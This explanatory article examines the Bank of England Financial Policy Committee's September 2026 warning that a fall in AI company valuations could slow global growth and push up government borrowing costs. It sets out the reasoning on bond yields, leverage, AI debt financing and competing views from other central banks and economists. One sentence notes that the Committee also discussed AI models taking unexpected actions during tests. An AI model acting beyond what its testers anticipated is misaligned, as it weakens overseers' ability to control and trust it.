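# How an AI valuation crash could spread to global growth and government bond yields: the Bank of England's September 2026 warning

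## The Committee, the markets in September 2026 and the terms used

The Financial Policy Committee of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, looks for weaknesses in the country's financial system and acts to reduce them. It met on 25 September 2026 and, in the record published five days later, warned that a fall in the value of artificial intelligence companies could slow global growth and push up the cost of government borrowing. Members also thought that several financial risks had become more likely to turn into losses at the same time.

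### The Committee and its record

Parliament created the Committee after the 2008 financial crisis, and the legislation took effect on 1 April 2013. Its first duty, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to the financial system as a whole. Its second duty, subject to the first, is to support the Government's economic policy, including growth and employment. Members must therefore consider how safety measures affect the economy. For example, extra capital makes a banking crisis less likely but loans more expensive.

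The Committee has twelve voting members: the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, four deputy governors, one of the Bank's executive directors, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (which regulates financial firms' conduct) and five members from outside. A Treasury official attends without a vote. The Committee's best-known tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, a layer of loss-absorbing capital that banks must hold in normal times and that the Committee can release in a downturn. It kept the buffer at 2% in September. It can also give directions to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank that supervises banks, and make recommendations, such as the one that limits mortgages that are very large relative to income to 15% of new lending. These powers can only make British institutions better able to absorb losses; they cannot control the share price of an American chipmaker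 or the yield on a Japanese bond.

The Monetary Policy Committee, which is separate from the Financial Policy Committee, sets interest rates. It decides Bank Rate, the rate the Bank of England pays commercial banks on the money they keep with it, and its job is to hold inflation at the Government's 2% target. Bank Rate influences the interest rates on mortgages, business loans and the government's own debt (Lyon, 2026, *How has Bank of England changed its bond sale programme?*). The governor and three of the deputy governors sit on both committees, and the two jobs can conflict because a rate rise that restrains inflation also strains anyone with heavy debts. On 28 September, three days after the Financial Policy Committee met, Lyon (2026), in *Interest rates will 'need to rise' if price pressures persist*, reported that Dave Ramsden, one of those deputies, was warning that rates might have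 to rise if inflation pressures kept building.

The Committee meets roughly once a quarter and publishes a record each time. The record gives its judgements and decisions, along with its reasons, which the law requires it to explain when it uses certain powers. Twice a year the Committee also issues a much longer Financial Stability Report. The 2026 editions appeared in July and on 26 November, so the September record is a short update between the two, and much of the reasoning behind it is in the July material. The record is partly meant for banks and investment funds. In June, for example, members told firms to check that their stress tests, and their assumptions about which asset prices move together, had kept up with events.

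The Committee describes what could happen and does not forecast that it will. In June it judged that a change of mind about AI's profitability "could trigger sharp adjustments in asset prices". Bank staff worked through the consequences for the July report and labelled the exercise a hypothetical scenario. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bailey also spoke of a possibility in a BBC interview on 1 October, saying, "You could see some correction of asset prices at some point." He gave no date or probability. A correction here is a fall in prices from levels that earnings do not support.

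The statement that linked troubles had become more likely only compares their likelihood with that at the previous meeting. A rise from 2% to 4% would fit it, as would one from 20% to 40%. Calm markets in the following months therefore do not refute the warning, and it is fair to complain that this makes it hard to prove wrong. It is easier to test the warning's reasoning about whether one loss would lead to the next, how large the losses would be, and whether banks could bear them.

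### An energy shock

War in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies since late February 2026. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil reaches the open sea, and attacks damaged energy infrastructure. Oil stayed around $100 a barrel for several months, against an average of about $68 over the previous decade, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Economists call this a negative supply shock, which raises prices and weakens output at the same time. It leaves a central bank without a good response, because raising interest rates to reduce inflation also deepens the slowdown.

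In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding, and energy prices fell almost to their pre-war level. The Committee finished its July report during this lull. Morningstar's *Bank of England Holds Rates Steady* reports that Catherine Mann, a member of the Monetary Policy Committee, cited the memorandum's collapse and the widening conflict as her reasons for voting to raise rates at the end of July. Energy prices then rose again, so the Committee's June and July texts describe an easier energy market than the one its members faced in September.

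The Committee voted six to three to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, with Mann in the minority, and the Bank announced the decision on 17 September. British inflation was lower than inflation in the euro zone or the United States, but Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England keeps interest rates on hold at 3.75 per cent* (2026) attributed that largely to regulated household energy bills. Because those bills follow market prices with a delay, some of the energy shock had not yet reached British inflation.

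### Government bonds

By September, government bond yields in several advanced economies were at levels not seen since 2008, according to the Committee's record as reported in Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). The UK's borrowing costs had reached that level by the start of the month, and Japanese yields were at their highest since the 1990s, according to The Irish Times' *Bond sell-off accelerates globally as investors bet on interest rate hikes* (2026).

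A government bond is a loan to a government that investors can trade. UK government bonds are called gilts. The holder receives a fixed payment each year, the coupon, and gets the face value back when the bond matures. The bond's market price changes, and its yield is the annual return that a buyer at today's price will earn by holding it to maturity. More exactly, the yield is the single interest rate at which all the promised payments, discounted back to today, add up to the price.

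That is why price and yield move in opposite directions. Take a ten-year bond with a face value of 100 and a coupon of 4%, bought for 100. Its yield is 4%. Now suppose that yields on such bonds go to 5%. Nobody will pay 100 for 4 a year when the same money buys 5 a year elsewhere, so the old bond must get cheaper until the discount makes up the difference:

Price = 4/1.05 + 4/1.05² + … + 4/1.05¹⁰ + 100/1.05¹⁰ ≈ 92.3

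The ten coupons are worth about 30.9 today and the final repayment about 61.4, so the holder has lost nearly 8% on one of the safest assets. Longer bonds lose more because they pay the low coupon for more years. The same one-point rise lowers the price of a two-year bond to about 98.1 and that of a thirty-year bond to about 84.6.

A rise in yields affects the government more slowly, because it goes on paying 4 a year on the old bond and pays the higher rate only on new borrowing, including borrowing to replace debt that falls due. The sooner its debt matures, the faster the rise reaches the public finances. In 2026 governments around the world were issuing debt at historically high levels, and more of it at short maturities. The Bank was also reducing its holdings of gilts, which it had built up from the 2008 crisis until 2021, through a programme called quantitative tightening. It overhauled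 the programme on the day it announced the September rate decision.

A long yield has two parts:

Long yield = average short-term interest rate expected over the bond's life + term premium

The term premium is the extra yield on a long-term bond over what investors expect to earn by lending for a few months at a time and renewing over the same period. The return from renewing depends on future short-term rates, which in the UK follow Bank Rate. If investors expect short-term rates to average 4% over ten years and the ten-year yield is 4.6%, the premium is 0.6 percentage points. Investors usually want a premium because the bond's price may fall before they need the money, or because inflation or a government's weak finances may reduce what they get back. The premium can turn negative when investors value the bond as a safe asset.

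The equation is an identity, because the term premium is defined as whatever remains of the yield after subtracting expected short rates. It cannot explain by itself why yields have moved, but it does separate the possible causes into two groups. Nobody observes the term premium directly, so analysts have to estimate expected short rates from models or surveys, and their estimates differ. The split matters a great deal for an AI crash, since bad news about growth would tend to lower expected short rates, while worry about public debt would raise the term premium. In the next edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Committee attributed the rise in UK yields since July mainly to expected short rates.

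### Shares and the AI boom

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and its valuation is its price relative to those profits. A simple model values a share by dividing next year's dividend by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With a dividend of 1, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, the share is worth 1/0.03, or about 33. If expected growth falls to 4%, the share is worth 25, a quarter less, even though the company has not yet lost any income. A one-point rise in the required return, which might follow from higher bond yields, would have the same effect.

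The Bank judges whether shares are expensive using the excess CAPE yield, which is the extra return that shares appear to offer over government bonds. CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, compares share prices with ten years of average profits after inflation. The excess yield is the inverse of that ratio, which gives profits as a percentage of price, minus the inflation-adjusted yield on government bonds. A low figure means shares are expensive. In June the figure for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, was falling towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble around 2000. Without the 30 stocks most affected by AI, it was still around its lowest since 2007, so AI was not the only reason shares were expensive.

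Because the measure uses profits from the last ten years, it makes a company whose profits are about to multiply look overpriced. The Bank acknowledges that traditional measures do not typically capture forecasts of strong long-term growth. But when its staff instead used the profits analysts expect over the next three years, the extra return was still close to historic lows.

An index of semiconductor companies had risen 97% between the start of the year and late June. AI companies made up around half of the S&P 500 by value, up from around a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 in turn made up around half of the value of all the world's listed shares, so its AI companies accounted for roughly a quarter of global share value. UK indices had far less exposure to AI companies.

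Companies were also changing how they paid for the boom. AI needs data centres full of specialised chips, and until 2025 the companies building them could mostly pay out of their own cash flow. That year the cost outgrew their cash flow, and they turned to bond markets, banks and private lenders. By early September 2026, AI-related borrowing for the year was already more than double the 2025 total. This added a risk of default, because companies must repay debt on set dates and their lenders rely on the money, whereas a share price can fall by half without anyone defaulting.

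### Leverage and repo

Leverage is the use of borrowed money to enlarge an investment, which also enlarges any losses. In the market for UK government bonds, or gilts, funds usually get leverage through repo, short for repurchase agreement. A fund sells a gilt to a lender for cash and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The difference in price is the interest, and the lender keeps the gilt if the fund fails to pay.

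Suppose a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy and professional investors, puts up 5 of its own money, borrows 95 through repo and buys 100 of the ten-year bond described above. Its assets are then 20 times its capital. If yields rise from 4% to 4.1%, the bond's value falls to about 99.2. An investor without debt would lose 0.8%, but the fund loses 16% of its capital and its leverage rises to nearly 24 times. To get back to 20, it must sell about 15 worth of bonds, which is called deleveraging. The lender may force it to sell by asking for more security or declining to renew the loan the next morning. The sales push prices down and yields up, causing losses at other funds with the same position.

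Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, has called the resilience of gilt repo "fundamental to the resilience of the sovereign bond market", on which she said the rest of British finance depends (Insurance Journal, 2025). Hedge funds also borrow to buy shares, through prime brokers, the divisions of large banks that lend to them. Those loans grew by around 40% worldwide in the year to mid-2026.

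Earlier that year, in the most volatile weeks after the war began, hedge funds sold gilts under pressure to reduce their leverage. The Bank of England found that these sales amplified the swings in gilt yields, but that the repo market kept working and trading stayed orderly. In September the Committee described hedge fund leverage in gilts as stable but elevated, and market moves up to that point as "mostly gradual".

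## The Committee's case: how an AI crash would spread

The September warning describes how a fall in AI share prices could lead to weaker global growth and higher government borrowing costs. The Committee had explained most of the steps in between in the record of its June meeting, which the Bank published on 7 July. The remaining steps come from other meetings.

| Step in the argument | When the Committee set it out |
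|---|---|
| Investors lose confidence in AI profits and AI shares fall sharply | June 2026, with more triggers in October 2025 and March 2026 |
| The fall weakens global growth | September 2026, with reasoning from June |
| Weaker growth raises government borrowing costs | September 2026, with reasoning from June |
| Funds that lose money on shares sell government bonds | March and November 2026 |
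| Several risks become more likely to strike together | March, June and September 2026 |

In September the Committee also discussed AI models that took unexpected actions during tests, as Financial News reported. That concern is separate from the argument about valuations.

### What could set off a correction

Members listed many possible triggers in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025). AI might improve or spread more slowly than investors expected, competition might cut profits, or power, data and raw materials might run short. Even a conceptual breakthrough could be a trigger, because it could change how much equipment powerful AI needs and so hurt companies that expect to earn their revenue from building data centres.

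The war also made energy a concern. In the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (published in April 2026), members noted that making key components and running data centres takes a great deal of energy, and that shortages of chemicals could delay construction. Early in the year, before the war, investors had sold shares in the hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud computing and AI data centres, because they worried about how much these companies needed to borrow and whether the spending would pay off.

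According to the Bank of England, Committee members said in June that holders of AI debt were relying on assumptions about future demand for computing, the timely supply of power to data centres, and how fast buildings and chips lose value. The last of these can determine whether a project makes money. Chips that cost 100 and earn 25 a year after running costs make a profit of about 8 a year if they last six years, because they lose about 17 of their value each year. If newer chips make them obsolete after four years, the same yearly earnings leave no profit.

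Investors can also misjudge AI when the technology works. Andrew Bailey described several ways this could happen in a speech on 9 November, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). Returns might fall short of expectations, a loss of public trust might lower the value of AI companies, or returns might arrive late, as they did with earlier technologies that had broad uses. To an investor who requires 8% a year, a profit of 100 due in five years is worth about 68 today. If it takes eight years, it is worth about 54, a fifth less.

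Bailey also thinks that investors are valuing competing companies as though all of them will succeed. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* reports that he told a House of Lords committee, earlier in 2026, "Everybody is currently priced to be a winner." He repeated the remark to the BBC on 1 October and, as Dina reports, gave Netscape as an example of an early leader that no longer exists. (He called it the first leader in internet search, although Netscape was known for its web browser.)

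Companies competing for the same profits can be overvalued as a group even though any one of them might turn out to be undervalued. If five companies have an equal chance of being the only winner in a market, and the winner's profits will be worth 100, each company is worth 20. Investors who value each at 60 pay 300 in total, three times what the profits are worth, although the company that wins will be worth more than they paid for it.

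Bailey has not said there is a bubble. "Bubble spotting is an imprecise science," he said in November. His deputy Sarah Breeden told the BBC earlier in the year that she expected "an adjustment at some point", and Bailey said her comments did not surprise him.

Once prices begin to fall, members expect concentration, momentum and leverage to make the fall larger. AI companies make up around half of the S&P 500, so a 40% fall in their shares would take about 20% off the index even if no other share moved. Anyone whose pension tracks the index would share the loss. Investors who bought because prices were rising may sell when prices fall, and those who borrowed to invest may be forced to sell.

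In June the Committee pointed to the rapid growth of leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of each day's return on a group of shares. A fund that promises double the return holds, in effect, £200 of shares for every £100 of its investors' money. After a 10% fall it has £180 of shares and £80 of investors' money, so it must sell £20 of shares to get back to a ratio of two. It does this after every fall, whatever its managers think of the price. In September the Committee warned that fast-growing debt and high leverage could amplify losses if investors suddenly changed their minds, according to The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026).

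### Why the Committee calls AI valuations stretched

In October 2025 the Committee said that the earnings yield on American shares (the inverse of the CAPE ratio) was close to its lowest level in 25 years and comparable to its level at the peak of the dot-com bubble. The five largest companies made up nearly 30% of the S&P 500, a larger share than at any time in the previous 50 years.

Valuations looked less alarming when compared with expected profits. The S&P 500 stood at 25 times the profits expected over the following year, which was high by historical standards but below the dot-com level. If CAPE was about as high as in 2000 and this ratio was lower, expected profits must have been further above their ten-year average than in 2000. Share prices in 2025 were therefore better supported by profits than in 2000, provided that analysts' forecasts for the next year were right.

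Shares fell when the war began, but not enough to change the Committee's view. In March it described the valuations of American AI companies as "particularly stretched". The excess CAPE yield was still close to its lowest level since before the 2008 financial crisis. By June prices had risen again, and members acknowledged that good profits explained part of the rise.

Bank of England staff wrote in *All chips in!* (2025), a post on the staff blog, that AI could transform the economy, which might justify high valuations, although many things made that outcome uncertain. In November 2026, after a sharp fall in AI shares, the Bank still considered valuations high on some measures and heavily dependent on technology companies earning the expected profits, according to now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

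These measures indicate how much of today's prices depends on future profits, and so how far prices could fall if those profits failed to appear. They are little use for predicting when prices will fall. They stood near dot-com levels in October 2025, and semiconductor shares then nearly doubled in the first half of 2026.

### Market value, planned spending and debt

News reports on the AI boom use figures in the trillions of dollars to measure different things. The News International's account of Bailey's BBC interview called some AI companies "multi-trillion dollar businesses", referring to their market value, which is the number of shares multiplied by the latest price. The trillions in *All chips in!* are the investment that staff expected AI's physical infrastructure to need over five years, with debt financing a significant share.

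AI-related borrowers worldwide had issued about $450 billion of debt in 2026 by early September, Dina reports, citing the Bank. In November, the Bank estimated that the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Off-balance-sheet commitments include leases and guarantees that a company has signed but does not count among its debts.

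Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in the week before that estimate appeared. The two sums are largely unrelated, because a fall in its share price takes no cash out of a company and leaves its debts unchanged. In the Committee's argument, market value determines how much shareholders can lose, planned spending determines how much business the builders and chipmakers can lose, and debt determines how much lenders can lose.

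### From share prices to global growth

In June, Committee members said that data centre construction was supporting investment and growth in regions that supply the AI industry, and that hopes that AI would raise productivity were shaping growth expectations. If investors decide that AI will earn less than they expected, companies will have less reason to build data centres and will find it harder to raise the money.

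Growth can slow even if AI investment only stops rising, because growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. If AI investment rises from 1% to 1.5% of a country's output in a year, it adds about half a percentage point to growth, before subtracting imported equipment. If it stays at 1.5% the next year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it falls back to 1%, it subtracts about half a point.

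Productivity affects the economy first through expectations. When economists lower their forecasts for the 2030s, a company that expected a richer economy may cancel a factory, even though output has not yet fallen. Investors in government debt use the same forecasts.

Tighter finance would spread the damage to countries with few AI companies of their own. In March, Committee members thought that a sharp AI correction could make it harder for British companies to raise money. In October 2025 they had said more broadly that any sharp correction could affect the cost and availability of finance for households and businesses. This may be the most important channel for the UK, because British share indices contain little AI but British companies borrow from investors who also hold American shares.

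### From growth to government borrowing costs

The Committee said in June that weaker growth prospects would directly increase borrowing by the governments whose outlook relies most on AI, because they could expect less tax revenue. It also thought that investors might demand higher yields and a larger term premium to compensate for uncertainty and the risk to public finances.

Markets had been expecting growth from AI to help governments carry their debts. A standard formula shows how much can depend on that:

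Next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The debt ratio is government debt as a share of GDP, the growth rate includes inflation, and the primary deficit is the deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP. Advanced economies' gross debt was 108.5% of GDP in 2024, and forecasts the Committee cited in October 2025 showed it rising to 113.3% by 2030. At an interest rate of 4% and with no primary deficit, a ratio of 108.5% falls to about 103% in ten years if growth is 4.5% a year, but rises to about 114% if growth is 3.5%. Lenders who expected the first path and now expect the second have reason to ask for a higher yield, which would make the debt grow even faster.

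A rise in government bond yields is the least certain step in the argument, because weaker growth also lowers expected short-term rates. Yields rise only if the term premium increases by more than those rates fall. The Committee said this could happen, "especially in jurisdictions with high and rising debt stocks relative to GDP". Even if yields fell slightly, a government could pay more interest because it might have to borrow much more.

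Forced selling could push yields up even if investors' view of the public finances didn't change. In March the Committee noted that hedge funds with positions in both shares and gilts might sell gilts after a sharp fall in shares, or that banks might lend less to such funds. Gilt sales after the outbreak of war had just reduced hedge funds' net borrowing through gilt repo by 21%, or £19 billion, to £74 billion. Those sales are only indirect evidence about an AI crash, because the pressure came from the bond market itself.

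The funds with the most leverage in gilts also held large positions in American and European government bonds. A loss of confidence in one country's debt could therefore spread to the UK even if Britain's own finances had not changed.

One point in the Bank's November report works against the September conclusion. The Bank thought AI companies were borrowing so much that they might be "contributing to upward pressure on global real interest rates", meaning rates after inflation. If so, a crash that ended the borrowing would relieve some of that pressure, benefiting governments and other borrowers.

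### Why several risks could strike together

The Committee has been watching weaknesses in three main areas: the prices of risky assets such as AI shares, government debt, and risky lending to companies. The last includes private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or public bond markets. In March members explained how a single event, a rise in energy prices, could hit all three. It would raise inflation and interest rates while slowing growth. Higher rates would make future AI profits worth less today, raise the interest bills of governments and indebted companies, and leave governments less able to help.

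One loss can also cause the next, as when a fund covers its losses on shares by selling gilts. The rule for the probability that two things both happen shows why such links matter:

Probability of both = probability of the first × probability of the second, given the first

If two unrelated risks each have a 10% chance of striking in a given year, the chance of both striking is 1%. If the first instead raises the chance of the second to 40%, the chance of both is 4%, even if each risk still has a 10% chance overall. Someone who studied the risks one at a time would see no change. The Committee gave no such figures, but the same logic lies behind its June advice that firms should check their assumptions about which asset prices move together.

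Bailey had made the argument to a wider audience before the September meeting. On 31 August, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, he wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. In a passage quoted by Eastern Eye, he wrote that "a large shock or combination of shocks could concurrently trigger multiple vulnerabilities". Alencar (2026), in *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*, reports that the dangers he named were heavy government borrowing, trouble in private credit and stretched AI prices.

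In September the Committee judged that linked risks had become more likely to turn into losses, and AI was only part of the reason. Financial News reports this judgement together with the rise in government bond yields. Members also said that the financial system had coped well with the higher yields so far.

### How the warning changed

In October 2025 the Committee treated AI shares and government debt largely as separate dangers. AI shares could fall if optimism faded. Government debt was under pressure from heavy borrowing and political deadlock in countries such as France and Japan. Members also worried about attacks on the independence of the US Federal Reserve. They thought the risk of a sharp market correction had increased, but they did not describe how AI profits could affect public debt.

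The war linked the risks to AI shares and government bonds more closely. In its record published in April, the Committee described how energy prices threatened both AI companies and governments, and how losses on shares could spread to gilts through hedge funds.

The July documents also linked AI profits to growth, and growth to public debt, and the Bank of England devoted a section of its Financial Stability Report to AI's effects on the economy and financial markets. Committee members still saw some reasons for calm in June, because AI companies' outstanding debt had been fairly modest at the start of the year and there was little evidence that their borrowing was making it harder for governments or other businesses to raise money.

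Both grounds had weakened by the autumn. The $450 billion of new debt had been taken on by early September, and in November the Bank said AI borrowing might be pushing up interest rates for everyone.

In June the Committee judged that simultaneous losses had become more likely since December 2025, and in September it judged that the likelihood had risen further since June. Much the same people made both judgements using similar methods, so the two are not independent. The changes in debt and bond yields over the period are better evidence of a rise in risk than the repeated warnings.

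Events in November partly tested the Committee's argument. Morningstar reports that AI share prices had swung wildly for weeks, and the Nasdaq lost $4 trillion during this period, although prices then partly recovered. The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified the moves by reducing their borrowing, as the Committee would expect. But "spillovers to other markets were limited", and the Bank said only that a more severe shock might lead investors to sell government bonds too. The episode therefore supports the first part of the Committee's argument, but a fall of that size and length did not spread from shares to bonds.

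By then the Bank was paying more attention to how companies were financing AI. It thought the growing range of markets involved was making the financial system more interconnected, and that opaque arrangements between companies made it hard to judge how much they could afford to repay.

### The European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve

Two other large central banks voiced similar concerns in November 2026. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists AI valuations among the main risks to financial stability, alongside weak public finances and geopolitical and trade tensions. The bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the foreword that current valuations depended on very ambitious profit expectations. He added that circular financing, in which AI companies fund their own customers, made it hard to tell how much real demand there was.

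The ECB was more concerned than the Committee with how losses would reach banks. Vujčić thought that euro area banks might have little direct exposure to an AI correction but could suffer through their strong links with investment funds and other non-bank firms. He put the responsibility for government debt on governments and said their efforts to reduce deficits were overdue. The ECB said inflation and growing worries about public finances were already pushing up long-term bond yields, without any AI crash.

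It also observed that optimism about AI was partly offsetting the harm from the energy shock. This supports the Committee's fear that several risks could hit at once, because if that optimism faded, the economy would feel the full effect of high energy prices just as share prices fell.

Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that the minutes of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates also showed concern about an AI bubble. Some committee members also floated a half-point rate rise for December. Higher rates could set off a correction. In the simple share model described earlier, adding half a point to the required return lowers the share's value from about 33 to about 29, or by 14%. A single rise in the Fed's short-term rate would probably add less than that to the return investors require over the long run, but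 AI shares are among the most sensitive to changes in that return because most of their profits lie in the future.

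## Two rival views: the damage stays limited, or rising bond yields come first

Many economists who think AI shares could crash do not accept the rest of the Committee's argument. Some expect a crash to hurt shareholders, slow growth for a while and probably lower government borrowing costs. Others expect bond yields to rise first and bring down AI shares. The two views are compatible, because the first is about the effects of a crash and the second is about its cause.

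### Why a crash might do limited damage

People who expect the damage to stay limited often concede that AI shares may be overpriced. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said in October 2025 that the AI boom might end in a bust, as the dot-com boom did. But he thought a bust was unlikely to become a systemic crisis, because cash-rich technology companies were paying for the investment themselves. "This is not financed by debt," he said, according to BusinessWorld's *AI investment boom may lead to bust, but not likely systemic crisis*.

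Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, made much the same argument that month. She also said that even a disappointing boom would leave something productive behind (Axios, *SF Fed's Mary Daly says AI bubble not immediate risk*, 2025). In a November 2025 speech, Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice-chair, contrasted AI with the dot-com era, saying the rise in AI shares was "more concentrated among established firms with actual earnings" (Roland, *US Fed Gov. Jefferson says AI stock swings pose less threat*, 2025). In his slides for the speech, he added that AI companies' share prices were lower relative to profits than at the 1990s peak (Jefferson, *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability*).

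A fall in share prices is also less dangerous than a banking crisis of the same size. An investor who bought £100 of shares without borrowing still has £50 if their price halves, and owes nothing. A bank that has lent out £100, using £95 of deposits and £5 of its own capital, cannot repay its depositors in full once it loses £6. Long before then, it will cut lending to protect its capital, and businesses unconnected to the original losses will struggle to borrow.

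Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared the AI boom with the American housing boom before the 2008 crisis. According to Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026), housing construction peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, and data-centre construction was less than half that size by mid-2026 but was growing faster than housing had.

Paul Donovan, chief economist of UBS Global Wealth Management, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Anatomy of an AI reckoning* (2026), where he imagines the months after a crash. In the first week the damage is mostly financial, and the main danger is a run on small banks that have lent to AI companies or hold their deposits. Two months later, speculative companies that relied on cheap money are cutting jobs, but few people outside the technology sector know anyone at risk. Consumers cut back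 less than after a housing crash because fewer people own much in shares. After six months, shares unrelated to AI begin to recover. He expects the long-term harm to be smaller than in 2008.

Part of Donovan's argument is that the boom was unusually narrow. It did involve unusually few companies, but AI companies made up about half of the S&P 500 by market value, so it was not narrow by that measure.

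### Profits and debts in 2026

The argument from real profits still had support a year later. Jason Wu, an assistant director in the IMF department that follows financial markets, told 葛 (2026), in *专访IMF全球市场分析部助理主管*, that hardly any dot-com companies had made money, whereas many AI companies were earning a lot. He also thought an AI correction might be only a market event and not a threat to the financial system, unless investors' borrowing made it worse.

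But Wu pointed out that the profits were unevenly spread. Chipmakers were earning large sums, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI model developers, were spending far more than they earned. The hyperscalers hoped that AI would raise their income from advertising and other businesses, but it was unclear whether any gains would last.

Accounting also makes profits look better while investment is rising. Suppose a cloud company pays 100 for chips that cost the chipmaker 30 to produce. The chipmaker reports a profit of 70 at once. The buyer expects the chips to last six years, so it reports a cost of only about 17 in the first year. Together the two companies report a profit of about 53 before any outside customer has paid. If the buyer stops ordering, the chipmaker's profit disappears immediately, but the buyer must keep reporting the cost of the old chips.

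A low price relative to profits is therefore weak reassurance if those profits depend on the boom. In March 2026, John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics thought the bubble in share valuations was over but that AI companies' soaring earnings might not last (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*).

The claim that AI companies were not borrowing to invest has held up much less well. Donovan had assumed that established AI companies would be reluctant to raise money during a bubble, but hyperscalers went from issuing less than 1% of the world's investment-grade bonds (those of borrowers with strong credit ratings) in 2024 to 10% in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IMF发出最严重警告* (2026).

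John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, accepted that AI companies were borrowing more, but thought they could manage the debt because they earned so much. He told Reuters that he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now".

Williams's reasoning applies better to Microsoft or Alphabet than to CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. By mid-October 2026, CoreWeave bonds that investors had bought at face value four months earlier were trading below 78 cents on the dollar. The price of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years, according to 许, in *科技股暴跌、美债避险交易卷土重来？*. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, estimated that the company was borrowing at about 9% to buy assets that returned around 1%.

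The IMF found more debt in circular financing deals between AI suppliers and their customers. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 of these deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. If the customer fails, Wu said, its backers can lose their shares, the customer may be unable to repay its debts, and the promised revenue never arrives.

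Federal Reserve officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Jeff Schmid, president of the Kansas City Fed, asked in August whether AI was becoming another industry too big to fail. Daly was more worried about borrowing than she had been in 2025, but noted that many of the promised investments had only been announced. A company can cancel a data centre before construction starts without leaving a useless building behind.

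The IMF also became more concerned during the year. In April, its *全球金融稳定报告* (2026) considered what would happen if the war slowed AI investment, and judged that the effect on financial stability so far seemed fairly limited. By October, the IMF listed an AI correction among the three main risks. Its October stress test, which combined an energy shock, higher bond yields and a fall in AI shares, found that the world's banks would remain resilient overall. But banks holding 22% of global banking assets would fall below regulators' capital requirements, up from 18% in the previous year's test. That is much better than in 2008, but those banks might have to cut lending.

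### Help from central banks and bonds

In a crash, central banks can lend cash to financial firms that own sound assets but cannot sell them quickly, which prevents forced sales. They can also cut interest rates to encourage spending. Donovan thinks the Federal Reserve could calm markets with loans alone, so high inflation need not stop it from acting in the first week.

Rate cuts would matter more in the following months. In *AI economic scenarios*, published in January 2026, David Rees, an economist at the asset manager Schroders, describes how technology companies could abandon their investment plans and the United States could enter a mild recession. Rising unemployment and weak demand would then allow the Fed to cut rates below neutral, the level that neither encourages nor restrains spending. Consumers would lead a recovery from late 2028. Rees assumes that governments would also help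 by spending more or taxing less.

Both kinds of stimulus looked harder to provide by October. Vamvakidis and Wu warned that high debt, rising inflation and expensive borrowing had left policymakers with much less room to respond than in the past. Investors expected the Fed to raise rates again in 2026 and once more in 2027. But they assumed the AI boom would continue, and a crash could quickly change their expectations.

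Afonso Borges, a bond strategist at the Swiss bank Julius Baer, expects an AI-led downturn to lower government bond yields. In a report quoted in 龙's *10年期收益率单周骤降17基点！AI交易动荡重燃美债避险属性*, he argued that such a downturn would resemble an ordinary fall in demand, which lowers inflation along with output. The central bank could then cut rates, which it cannot easily do after an energy shock, and the prospect of cuts would lower yields.

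Demand for safe assets could lower yields further. If more investors want government bonds, bond prices rise until enough current owners are willing to sell, and yields fall as prices rise. People often describe this as money moving from shares into bonds, but share sales take no money out of the stock market as a whole, because another investor buys each share sold.

A crash could also reduce the supply of bonds that compete with government bonds. John Briggs, a strategist at the bank Natixis, argued that investors whose AI bonds are losing value will be less willing to buy new ones. If AI companies then borrow less, investors have more money to lend to governments.

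Citi (2026) took a similar view of bonds in February. Its strategists expected bonds to protect investors against falling shares again, because they thought the next downturn would bring lower inflation. In 2022, high inflation had caused losses on both shares and bonds.

Market moves in mid-October gave some support to these predictions. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 5.5% in a week, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds (Treasuries) fell by about 0.17 percentage points, even though inflation was higher than expected. The lower yield raised the bonds' price by roughly 1.3%, so an investor with equal amounts in shares and bonds would have recovered about a quarter of the loss on the shares. Part of the bond rally came from funds buying to close bets on falling bond prices, which is not evidence of lasting demand for safety.

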